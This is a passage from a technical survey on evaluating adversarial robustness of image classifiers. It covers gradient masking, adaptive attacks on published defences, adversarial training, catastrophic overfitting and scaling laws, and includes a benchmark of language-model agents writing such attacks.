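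Later papers treated the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask their gradients without showing any of the five signs. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might not cover every case. The absence of all five signs is therefore weak evidence that an evaluation is sound, even though the presence of any one is good evidence that it is flawed.

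### Indicators of attack failure

The five signs come from comparing the results of whole tests. Pintor and colleagues instead examined what happens during each attack run and defined six indicators that a program can check.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
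| Silent success | the last image is classified correctly, but an earlier one in the run was not | keep the best image from the run |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or longer ones |
| Transfer failure | the image fools a substitute network but not the defended one | attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no perturbation limit | a different loss |

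The program checks for unstable predictions by comparing the loss at the image with the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001. It checks for incomplete optimisation by tracking the best loss so far and calculating the share of its total improvement that came in the last ten steps. For example, if the best loss improved by 3 over the whole run and by 0.1 in the last ten steps, the share is 3.3%, and the indicator triggers.

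Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the final image of each run, even when that image did not fool the network and an earlier one had.

The recommended first step is to check the gradients and the stability of the predictions on a few images, because a problem with either would make a full attack a waste of computation. The tester then runs the attack, checks the other indicators, makes the suggested repairs and repeats the attack on the affected images.

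Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences, including distillation. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images for the other six.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
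| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The original JPEG test attacked the network without its compression step and relied on the adversarial examples transferring to the full defence. The DLR loss failed on deep neural rejection because the network gave almost equal scores to all classes for unusual images, which brought the loss's denominator close to zero. A tester who switched from cross-entropy to DLR as a general fix for masking would have overestimated that defence's robustness by 17 points or more.

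No indicator triggered when Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. But when they ran APGD on six other published robust networks, the last indicator triggered on at least two of ten images for each network. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

That conclusion seems too strong. For two of the six, the networks from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* and *MMA Training*, the lowest robust accuracy on RobustBench's April 2026 list is still the AutoAttack figure. The indicator shows that an unlimited attack got stuck on some images, which is a reason to try another attack, but it does not show that the measured robust accuracy is far from the true value.

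### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, designers knew that they should test a defence with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They examined 13 defences from leading conferences and found attacks that defeated or greatly weakened every one. Twelve of the 13 design teams replied and confirmed the results.

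The table shows robust accuracy for six of the defences on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ limit was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Originally reported | New attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | removed numerically unstable steps |
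| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | used more and longer steps, then a different attack |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | included the random mixing in every gradient |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | averaged 40 gradients at each step |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | used a better loss and targeted each class |

Mixup inference averages the network's outputs over blends of the input with other images. The network had 42.5% robust accuracy without this defence, so mixup inference added at most 1.4 points.

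Several of the defences did worse than ordinary adversarial training. ME-Net reached 32%, while the same network design reached over 40% with adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding had shown the same pattern in 2018. The defences probably did worse because masked gradients also weaken the attack used during training, so the network learns to resist only weak adversarial examples.

#### Attacks that stop too early

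Most of these results required no new technique. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity used only ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three runs per image. They then switched to the Brendel–Bethge attack, which works along the decision boundary, and found adversarial examples for the remaining images.

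The original paper reported results for several attacks, but three of them were the basic iterative method, PGD and a version with momentum. These are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too.

#### Losses that reward the wrong thing

An attack can also fail because raising its loss does not bring the classifier closer to an error. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack whose loss was the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 3 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 1. If a change to the image adds 5 to both, the loss rises from 1 to 6, but the prediction is still correct because the scores are now 8 and 6.

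Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect search for its maximum could end on a correctly classified image. They replaced it with the score of a chosen wrong class minus the highest score among all the other classes, which is positive only if the chosen class has the highest score. Once it did, the attack raised that score further so that the defence would not reject the image for low confidence.

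#### Detectors

Some defences reject suspicious images instead of trying to classify them correctly. *The Odds Are Odd*, one of the 13, proposes a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits change. PGD produces images that the classifier labels with unusually high confidence, while the Carlini–Wagner attack produces images so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their class. The detector recognises both kinds, and the paper reports that it caught 71.4% of attacks.

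The new attack chose an ordinary image x_t from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z is the list of logits and x′ is the altered image. The result looks normal to the detector because its logits nearly match those of an ordinary image. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the altered images. When the attack also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none. EOT alone had not been enough in the designers' own test, because they had applied it to an attack that still aimed for high confidence.

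Combining several detectors does not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks that defeated combinations of detectors with little distortion to the image. The combinations were not much harder to fool than their individual parts.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Its defence makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and feeds them to the network together. It takes predictions from several of the network's layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of a layer that is strongly wrong. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score, then each class's highest score across the layers, and uses the third-highest remaining value for each class.

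As further evidence for the defence, the designers pointed out that when an attack could change an image without limit, the result looked like the target class, as it does with adversarially trained networks. This seemed to show that the gradients were meaningful.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* re-tested the defence with its public code. The table shows how robust accuracy on 100 images fell as the attack improved, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

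| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + examples made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging, more steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, attacking that version, and transferring the resulting images to the real defence. Most of the images fooled it, which they would not have done if CrossMax had been the source of robustness. CrossMax had mainly been masking the gradients.

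These figures come from a version without adversarial training. The designers got their highest figures with larger networks, longer training and, in some cases, adversarial training, but they have not released those networks. With only 100 images, the final figures are also uncertain by several points, but this uncertainty cannot explain a fall of 50 points on CIFAR-10.

Zimmermann and colleagues devised a unit test that would have exposed the flaw in the original evaluation. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the same attack. Any failure must therefore be due to the attack. In this test, the original attack succeeded on only 60% of the images.

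The first version of the re-evaluation also had an error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation limit from the previous stage's result instead of the original image. After k stages, a pixel could have changed by up to k × 8/255. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program tests them on the original defence.

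### Purification with generative models

Purification defences use a generative model to redraw the image before classification and so remove the attacker's changes. PixelDefend was an early example. Newer purification defences use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images. They add noise to the input and then remove it over many steps. Because this process is random and very long, an attacker has to average over the noise and carry the gradient correctly through every step.

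*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on testing robustness, describes a re-evaluation in which Kassis and colleagues found that existing attacks calculated incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps. They released a tool, DiffBreak, that calculates them correctly. Robust accuracies measured with the incorrect gradients may be far too high. PixelDefend's fall from 46% to 9% shows how large such an error can be, but the size of the error may be different for any particular diffusion model.

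Some purification defences keep most of their robust accuracy under adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image and reconstruct it. One model, Hyperprior, lost its robust accuracy under adaptive attacks, a typical case of gradient masking. Two models designed to produce more realistic reconstructions lost only a little. For one of these, PGD with the true gradients was usually the strongest attack or close to it, as expected when the gradients are useful. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, however, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes did better, which suggests some masking at larger limits. These models are worth testing further, but independent attackers have had less time to study them than to study the older defences.

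Adversarial training can also mask gradients. According to *Auto-ART*, Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, does this under certain training settings, which leads to overestimated results.

### Can language models find the attacks?

Designing adaptive attacks takes skilled work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it instead. The tests used agents, which are programs that let a language model write code, run it and decide what to do next.

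An agent receives the defence's code, a working forward pass, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It must alter each image within that limit, using any method, and return the results. A program then measures the defence's accuracy on the altered images, so the score does not depend on anyone's opinion of the attack.

*AutoAdvExBench* has one set of 24 defences that Google researchers rewrote in simple code for a self-study course, and another of 51 implementations taken from research code. To find the 51, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025, first version) searched more than 600,000 papers and picked out 211 that described sufficiently different defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 46 papers.

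| Agent | Exercise defences broken | Research-code defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. This rule does not compare the result with the designers' claim. AutoAttack leaves the *MMA Training* network on RobustBench with 41.44% robust accuracy, just under half its clean accuracy of 84.36%. An agent could therefore "break" that network with a standard attack, without showing that anyone had overestimated its robustness. The rule can also make success impossible. If a network has 90% clean accuracy and 50% true robust accuracy, no attack can bring it below the 45% threshold. The first version also reports the average robust accuracy across all defences, which has no such cut-off.

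The first version shows where the agents had trouble. It divided the work into four tasks, and its best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed each one for the following number of research-code defences.

| Task | Defences out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Run a useful FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to an iterative attack | 11 |

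Many failures had little to do with adversarial examples. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the language models kept calling functions that version lacked. But the agents also lacked the central skill of an adaptive attacker. When a defence's masked gradients were nonzero but pointed in useless directions, the agents never found the right fix.

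Much stronger language models have since replaced all of those tested, so the 37% is weak evidence of what agents can do now. Newer scores are hard to find. In March 2026, the project's public table of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What makes an adaptive evaluation convincing

Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Copying an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence is therefore not enough. The tester has to work out what would make this particular defence fail, and try that.

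A claim of robustness must be precise enough to refute. It should state the dataset, the norm, the perturbation limit, the robust accuracy and what the attacker knows. The designers should publish their code and trained network. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation. A defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if the attacks are equally successful.

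The final attack has to come after the last change to the defence. If the designers alter the defence after an attack succeeds and then rerun the same attack, they can show only that the new version stops that attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which researchers should not use to tune a network.

A simple attack is usually better evidence than an elaborate one, because its failures are easier to diagnose. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* tested its defence with an attack that combined four terms in one loss, and the attack did poorly. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term had outweighed the rest. Their simpler attack started from a confidently misclassified image and moved it gradually back towards the original until it passed the defence's checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector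 caught none of the images.

Testing the parts of a defence separately can show where its robustness comes from. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier without its random preprocessing, they could not reduce accuracy below 10%. Training on incomplete images had made the classifier slightly robust, so they did not expect a better attack on the full defence to reduce accuracy to 0%.

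An adaptive attack should also do clearly better than one that ignores the defence. For mixup inference, the designers' adaptive attack reduced accuracy to about 57%, while an attack that ignored the mixing reduced it to 63.4%. Because the gain was so small, Tramèr and colleagues read the source code. They found that the attack averaged the final adversarial examples from several failed runs, when it should have averaged the gradients at every step.

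Even a good adaptive attack cannot prove that no stronger one exists, but some results make a large further drop in accuracy unlikely. After reducing the accuracy of asymmetrical adversarial training to 37%, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of PGD steps to 200 and used ten random restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple and had no obvious source of masking. Its gradients produced recognisable images, which is further evidence, though weak on its own, as *Ensemble everything everywhere* showed.

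## Training networks on the attacks

Adversarial training runs an attack on the training images and trains the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences in 2018 and reduced the accuracy of all but two below the published figures. Both of those two used adversarial training, as does nearly every network now near the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list.

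### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that any permitted change can cause:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over training images x with true classes y. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the designer chooses θ to minimise the result.

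Adversarial training discards faint signals, even ones that are reliable when many are combined. Suppose a linear classifier's score, w·x + b, should be positive for one class and negative for the other. An ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every pixel by up to ε, can move the score towards the wrong side by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If a pixel's value is on average m higher than usual in one class and m lower in the other, a weight of size |w| on that pixel moves the average score |w|m towards the right side, but lets the attacker move it back by |w|ε. The weight therefore helps under attack only if m is larger than ε.

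For a neural network, the inner maximum has no such formula, and training approximates it with PGD.

### One training step and its cost

With a K-step attack, a training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run K steps of PGD on each image to raise its loss.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower the loss.
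4. Go on to the next batch and attack it afresh, because the old adversarial examples suited the old weights.

Danskin's theorem justifies step 3. If the attack has found the worst change, the program can compute the weight gradient while holding that change fixed, even though the worst change depends on the weights. With a weak attack, this condition fails and the network learns from images that are not the worst ones.

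*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures computation in units of one forward pass. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes two, because its backward pass needs only the gradient for the image. The table applies the same count to other kinds of training. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also uses the unaltered image.

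| Training method | Attack | Weight update | Total | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1× |
| FGSM | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.7× |
| PGD, K steps | 2K | 3 | 2K + 3 | (2K + 3)/3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 20 | 3 | 23 | 7.7× |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 21 | 6 | 27 | 9× |

By this count, TRADES takes 17% more work than PGD training with ten steps. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at 8%, because it counts only one extra forward pass for the unaltered image.

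### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM examples would avoid most of the extra computation, but partway through training the network can abruptly lose nearly all its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a limit of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, or one pass through the training images. In three runs, this happened between epochs 19 and 21. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. These are the measurements on either side of the collapse:

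| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

By the end, FGSM's single step no longer pointed towards errors. Its changes to the images were nearly harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images, which explains why clean accuracy rose. The training had created gradient masking. Testing with only a short attack would not have revealed this, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse.

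Training does not reverse the collapse because the training loss barely changes when it happens. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. Along this line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by about three-quarters.

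One early remedy was to start FGSM from a random point. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* tested it along with two later methods. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step, and lᵖ-FGSM changes the norm that shapes the step and adds no noise. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives these AutoAttack results for a CIFAR-10 network at two limits:

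| Training attack | Clean, 2/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Clean, 12/255 | Robust, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.81% | 74.72% | 80.23% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 90.64% | 71.47% | 61.65% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 89.27% | 73.14% | 62.56% | 30.17% |
| lᵖ-FGSM | 89.02% | 76.14% | 71.12% | 32.13% |

All four methods work at the small limit, so testing only there would give a designer no reason to prefer one. Measured accuracy also depends on the attack used in the test. At 8/255, the network trained with lᵖ-FGSM had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

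Pan's remedy uses the averaged weights. After each batch, the program multiplies the old average by 0.9995 and adds 0.0005 times the current weights, so the average mostly reflects the last few thousand batches. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on images held back from training. If that accuracy is too far below the best so far, the program replaces the current weights with the average and continues training. It can do this up to five times.

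Pan combined these resets with a loss that keeps the outputs for the original and altered images close together. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, but none did with them. Mean robust accuracy over four runs was 50.45% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it was 27.15%, slightly above a multi-step method that needed about twice as much computation. Resets do not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because there the average eventually drifts too.

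### Robust overfitting

Training on multi-step attacks usually avoids the sudden collapse, but it has a slower problem called robust overfitting. Networks usually train with large weight updates first and smaller ones later. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows robust overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD and tested with 20 steps. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped when the updates first became smaller, at epoch 100, and then declined as training continued.

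The simplest remedy is to stop training early. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) held back 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40 PGD steps after every epoch, and kept the weights that were most accurate on the attacked images. Choosing the weights with the test images would inflate the final score.

The leaderboard gives a rough idea of how much stopping training early helps. Mądry and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers deep and 10 times as wide as a basic version) has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) used the same objective but stopped early, and its network reached 53.42%. That network is twice as wide, but three other papers on the list trained both widths and gained only 0.7 to 0.8 points from the wider one. Stopping early and other training settings therefore probably account for most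 of the nine-point difference.

Changing the objective or the data can also reduce robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that it disappeared when the attack and the weight update used different objectives, where the attack raised the margin and the update lowered cross-entropy. A large supply of new training images also helps, because the network cannot memorise them all.

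### TRADES and the cost in clean accuracy

Plain adversarial training asks for the right class on the altered image only. TRADES has two terms:

L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities move when the image changes. The attack searches for the change that moves them most, and β sets the weight of the second term.

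In an invented example with two classes, network A gives the true class a probability of 80% on the original image and 50% under attack. Network B gives it 65% and 60%.

| | Ordinary loss | Divergence | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.416 | 1.187 |
| Network B | 0.431 | 0.005 | 0.436 | 0.457 |

With β = 1, training prefers A, which is more confident on clean images. With β = 5, it prefers B, which is steadier.

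The effect of β depends on the network. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), raised β from 2 to 6 on a transformer trained with generated images. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy changed by only 0.6 points and was highest at β = 3. They cite earlier work that found β = 5 best for WideResNets.

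TRADES does not clearly beat plain adversarial training. The original TRADES network scores 53.08% on the leaderboard, about the same as plain adversarial training with early stopping, although TRADES was tested at a slightly smaller perturbation limit. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the choice of loss mattered a good deal when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and less once they added generated images.

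#### Why robustness can cost accuracy

An invented example, similar to one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, shows why some trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable. Each image has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the class 90% of the time. It also has 1,000 faint features, each averaging +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, with independent random noise of standard deviation 0.1.

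The average of the faint features has a standard deviation of only 0.003, so without an attack, a classifier that uses it is right almost every time. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.03 moves that average to the wrong side of zero, which makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time, attacked or not, so it is more robust but about ten points less accurate on clean inputs.

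#### How large the cost is in practice

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks. The gap to the best ordinary network is 12 points on average for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, but it reflects older or smaller designs as well as robust training. The table therefore compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design. For about half of the networks, Bunzel had to use a closely related design, and the last column excludes these.

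| Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Average gap | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | −8.5 | −8.5 |

These averages include many old networks, and robust training now reduces clean accuracy by less. On RobustBench, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy and no robustness. The best-known version trained with 20 million generated images has 67.31% robust accuracy and 92.44% clean accuracy, which is 2.3 points lower than the ordinary network's. This comparison slightly favours robust training, because the ordinary network was not trained on the generated images.

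### From 44.04% to 73.71%

These RobustBench entries show some of the steps by which the top CIFAR-10 score rose at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Each figure is the lowest known robust accuracy for that model.

| Paper | Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
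| *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
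| *Robust Principles* (2023) | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Most steps changed several things at once. Pairs of entries that differ in fewer ways give a better idea of what each change contributed.

The 2020 paper trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra real images. The extra images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy by almost six points.

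*Generated images.* The paper on the Decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss reports 57.09% accuracy under attack for a WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images, and 67.73% for a slightly smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million generated ones. The generated images come from models trained on CIFAR-10, so they add variety but no new photographs. Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on a small transformer by changing only the share of generated images in training. Accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.85% with no generated images to 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated.

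The quality of the images matters as well as the number. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% with 100 million images from a 2021 paper and 67.31% with 20 million from the better generator used in 2023, though the training settings may also have differed. Real images were still better in 2021, when *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* reported 66.56% for a WideResNet-70-16 with extra real images and 64.20% with a million generated ones.

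One 2021 paper lists the same WideResNet-34-R at 62.54% with weight averaging and 61.56% without it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that averaging mattered mainly when training data were scarce.

With a million generated images and the same method, robust accuracy rose with network size, from 56.66% for a PreActResNet-18 to 60.73% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 64.20% for a WideResNet-70-16. The even deeper WideResNet-106-16 added only 0.4 points.

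*Architecture.* RaWideResNet changes the layout of a WideResNet and gained 0.4 points with the same number of generated images.

Data therefore contributed most, followed by network size, while weight averaging and architecture each added a point or less. A large network needs a large dataset to benefit fully, so the gains do not simply add up.

Debenedetti and colleagues reached a similar ranking with a different method. They trained 320 networks and fitted a model to predict robust accuracy from each network's settings. The most useful predictors were generated data, the loss and the number of weights.

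### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much more data and larger networks could raise the CIFAR-10 score. They did 238 training runs, and their main fits used eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights. The training sets had 5 million to 100 million generated images, and training used nearly every image only once. All the runs used TRADES with ten attack steps and β = 5.

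They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their seven sets of images ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. One of their three scaling laws predicts the loss of a network with N weights trained on D images:

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. Doubling the number of weights cuts the first term by about 15%. The last term, E, remains no matter how large the network and dataset become. At an FID of zero, A is 6.69, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. E rises as image quality falls, reaching about 0.56 at an FID of 1.65.

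A separate fit converts loss into accuracy under 40-step PGD:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L

For 366 million weights, 500 million images and an FID of 1.65, the two formulas give a loss of 0.695 and an accuracy of about 73.6%. This is very close to the 73.71% accuracy of the network of that size under AutoAttack. However, PGD usually leaves accuracy about a point higher than AutoAttack does, and the actual training data included some real images.

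#### How to spend the computation

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. The corresponding constant for a language model is 6. The constant is much larger here because a convolutional filter uses each weight at many positions and every training step includes an attack.

Under the law, N and D should increase at about the same rate when the generated images are good. By that standard, the 2023 record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, WideResNet-82-8, on more images. It has 79 million weights instead of 267 million. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, and the smaller network takes less than a third of the computation to run. They estimate that a network half the best size generally needs only about 10% more training computation to get the same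 result.

The record network, a WideResNet-94-16, was trained on 500 million samples. One in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image, and the rest were drawn from 300 million generated images, with some repeats. Another network reached 71.7% without any real images, which suggests that real images are not essential once the generated ones are good enough.

#### The predicted ceiling

With unlimited weights and perfect images, the loss is 0.48 and the accuracy formula gives 89.8%. With unlimited images at an FID of 1.65, the same formulas give only about 84%, so better image generators would help more than further scaling.

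Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level performance, which they put at about 90%, would require around 10³⁰ operations. Running these on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 would take about 3,000 years.

The ceiling is a long extrapolation from networks that score below 75%. A second version of the law, which treats image quality differently, gives an E of 0.52 and therefore a ceiling of about 87% under the accuracy formula. The laws also describe only one training method and one family of networks, so a better method could have a different limit.

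### The human trial

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the method is limited, or that some attacked images no longer show their original class. To find out, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 test images on which the record network failed under AutoAttack. They assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

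People did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole test set. GPT-4's accuracy was 85.31%.

An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants chose its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants made the same mistake, because the attack had made the picture look like another class. The rest were too unclear to classify.

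| Measure | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

RobustBench's limits are based on the assumption that permitted changes do not alter an image's true class. The trial suggests that this assumption fails for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images at the 8/255 limit. A network that gave the changed versions of those images the same labels as people do would lose points.

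The exact figures are uncertain. Three team members are a small, unrepresentative sample, and seeing the altered images first may have helped them with the originals. The assumption about the other 7,371 images, if anything, makes the human average too high. An attack designed to fool people rather than the network might also have confused them more often. The human figure is therefore best treated as a rough upper estimate of how a person would score in a fair test.

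The result is close to the predicted ceiling of 89.8%, which is some evidence for the prediction, but the match could be partly luck because both figures are uncertain. The evidence that some images become invalid is stronger, because anyone can check by looking at them.

### An earlier forecast

Debenedetti and colleagues had fitted a simpler law to their 320 networks in 2023. They divided the runs into 19 ranges of training computation, took the best AutoAttack result in each, and found that

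accuracy = C × (computation)^0.01

With an exponent that small, ten times as much computation would raise accuracy only from 60% to 61.4%. Their best network had 60.14%. Reaching 73.71% along this curve would take several hundred million times as much computation, or nearly a million times if the exponent were 0.015 and had been rounded down.

Bartoldson and colleagues reached that level the next year. By their formula, the record network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, only about 35 times as many as the most demanding setup that Debenedetti and colleagues tested. The earlier forecast failed because it was based on networks trained with at most a million generated images, so it described the effect of adding computation when data are limited. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that networks trained with generated images improved faster, and they recommended more work on extra data.

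Their curve may also have been too low from the start. They tried to reproduce a published network with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58% and reached 59.92%, even after checking the original code. They concluded that some of the best methods depend on small details of the training setup.

Both papers conclude that more computation alone will not solve the problem, and Debenedetti and colleagues add that electricity use grows almost in proportion to computation.

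### ImageNet

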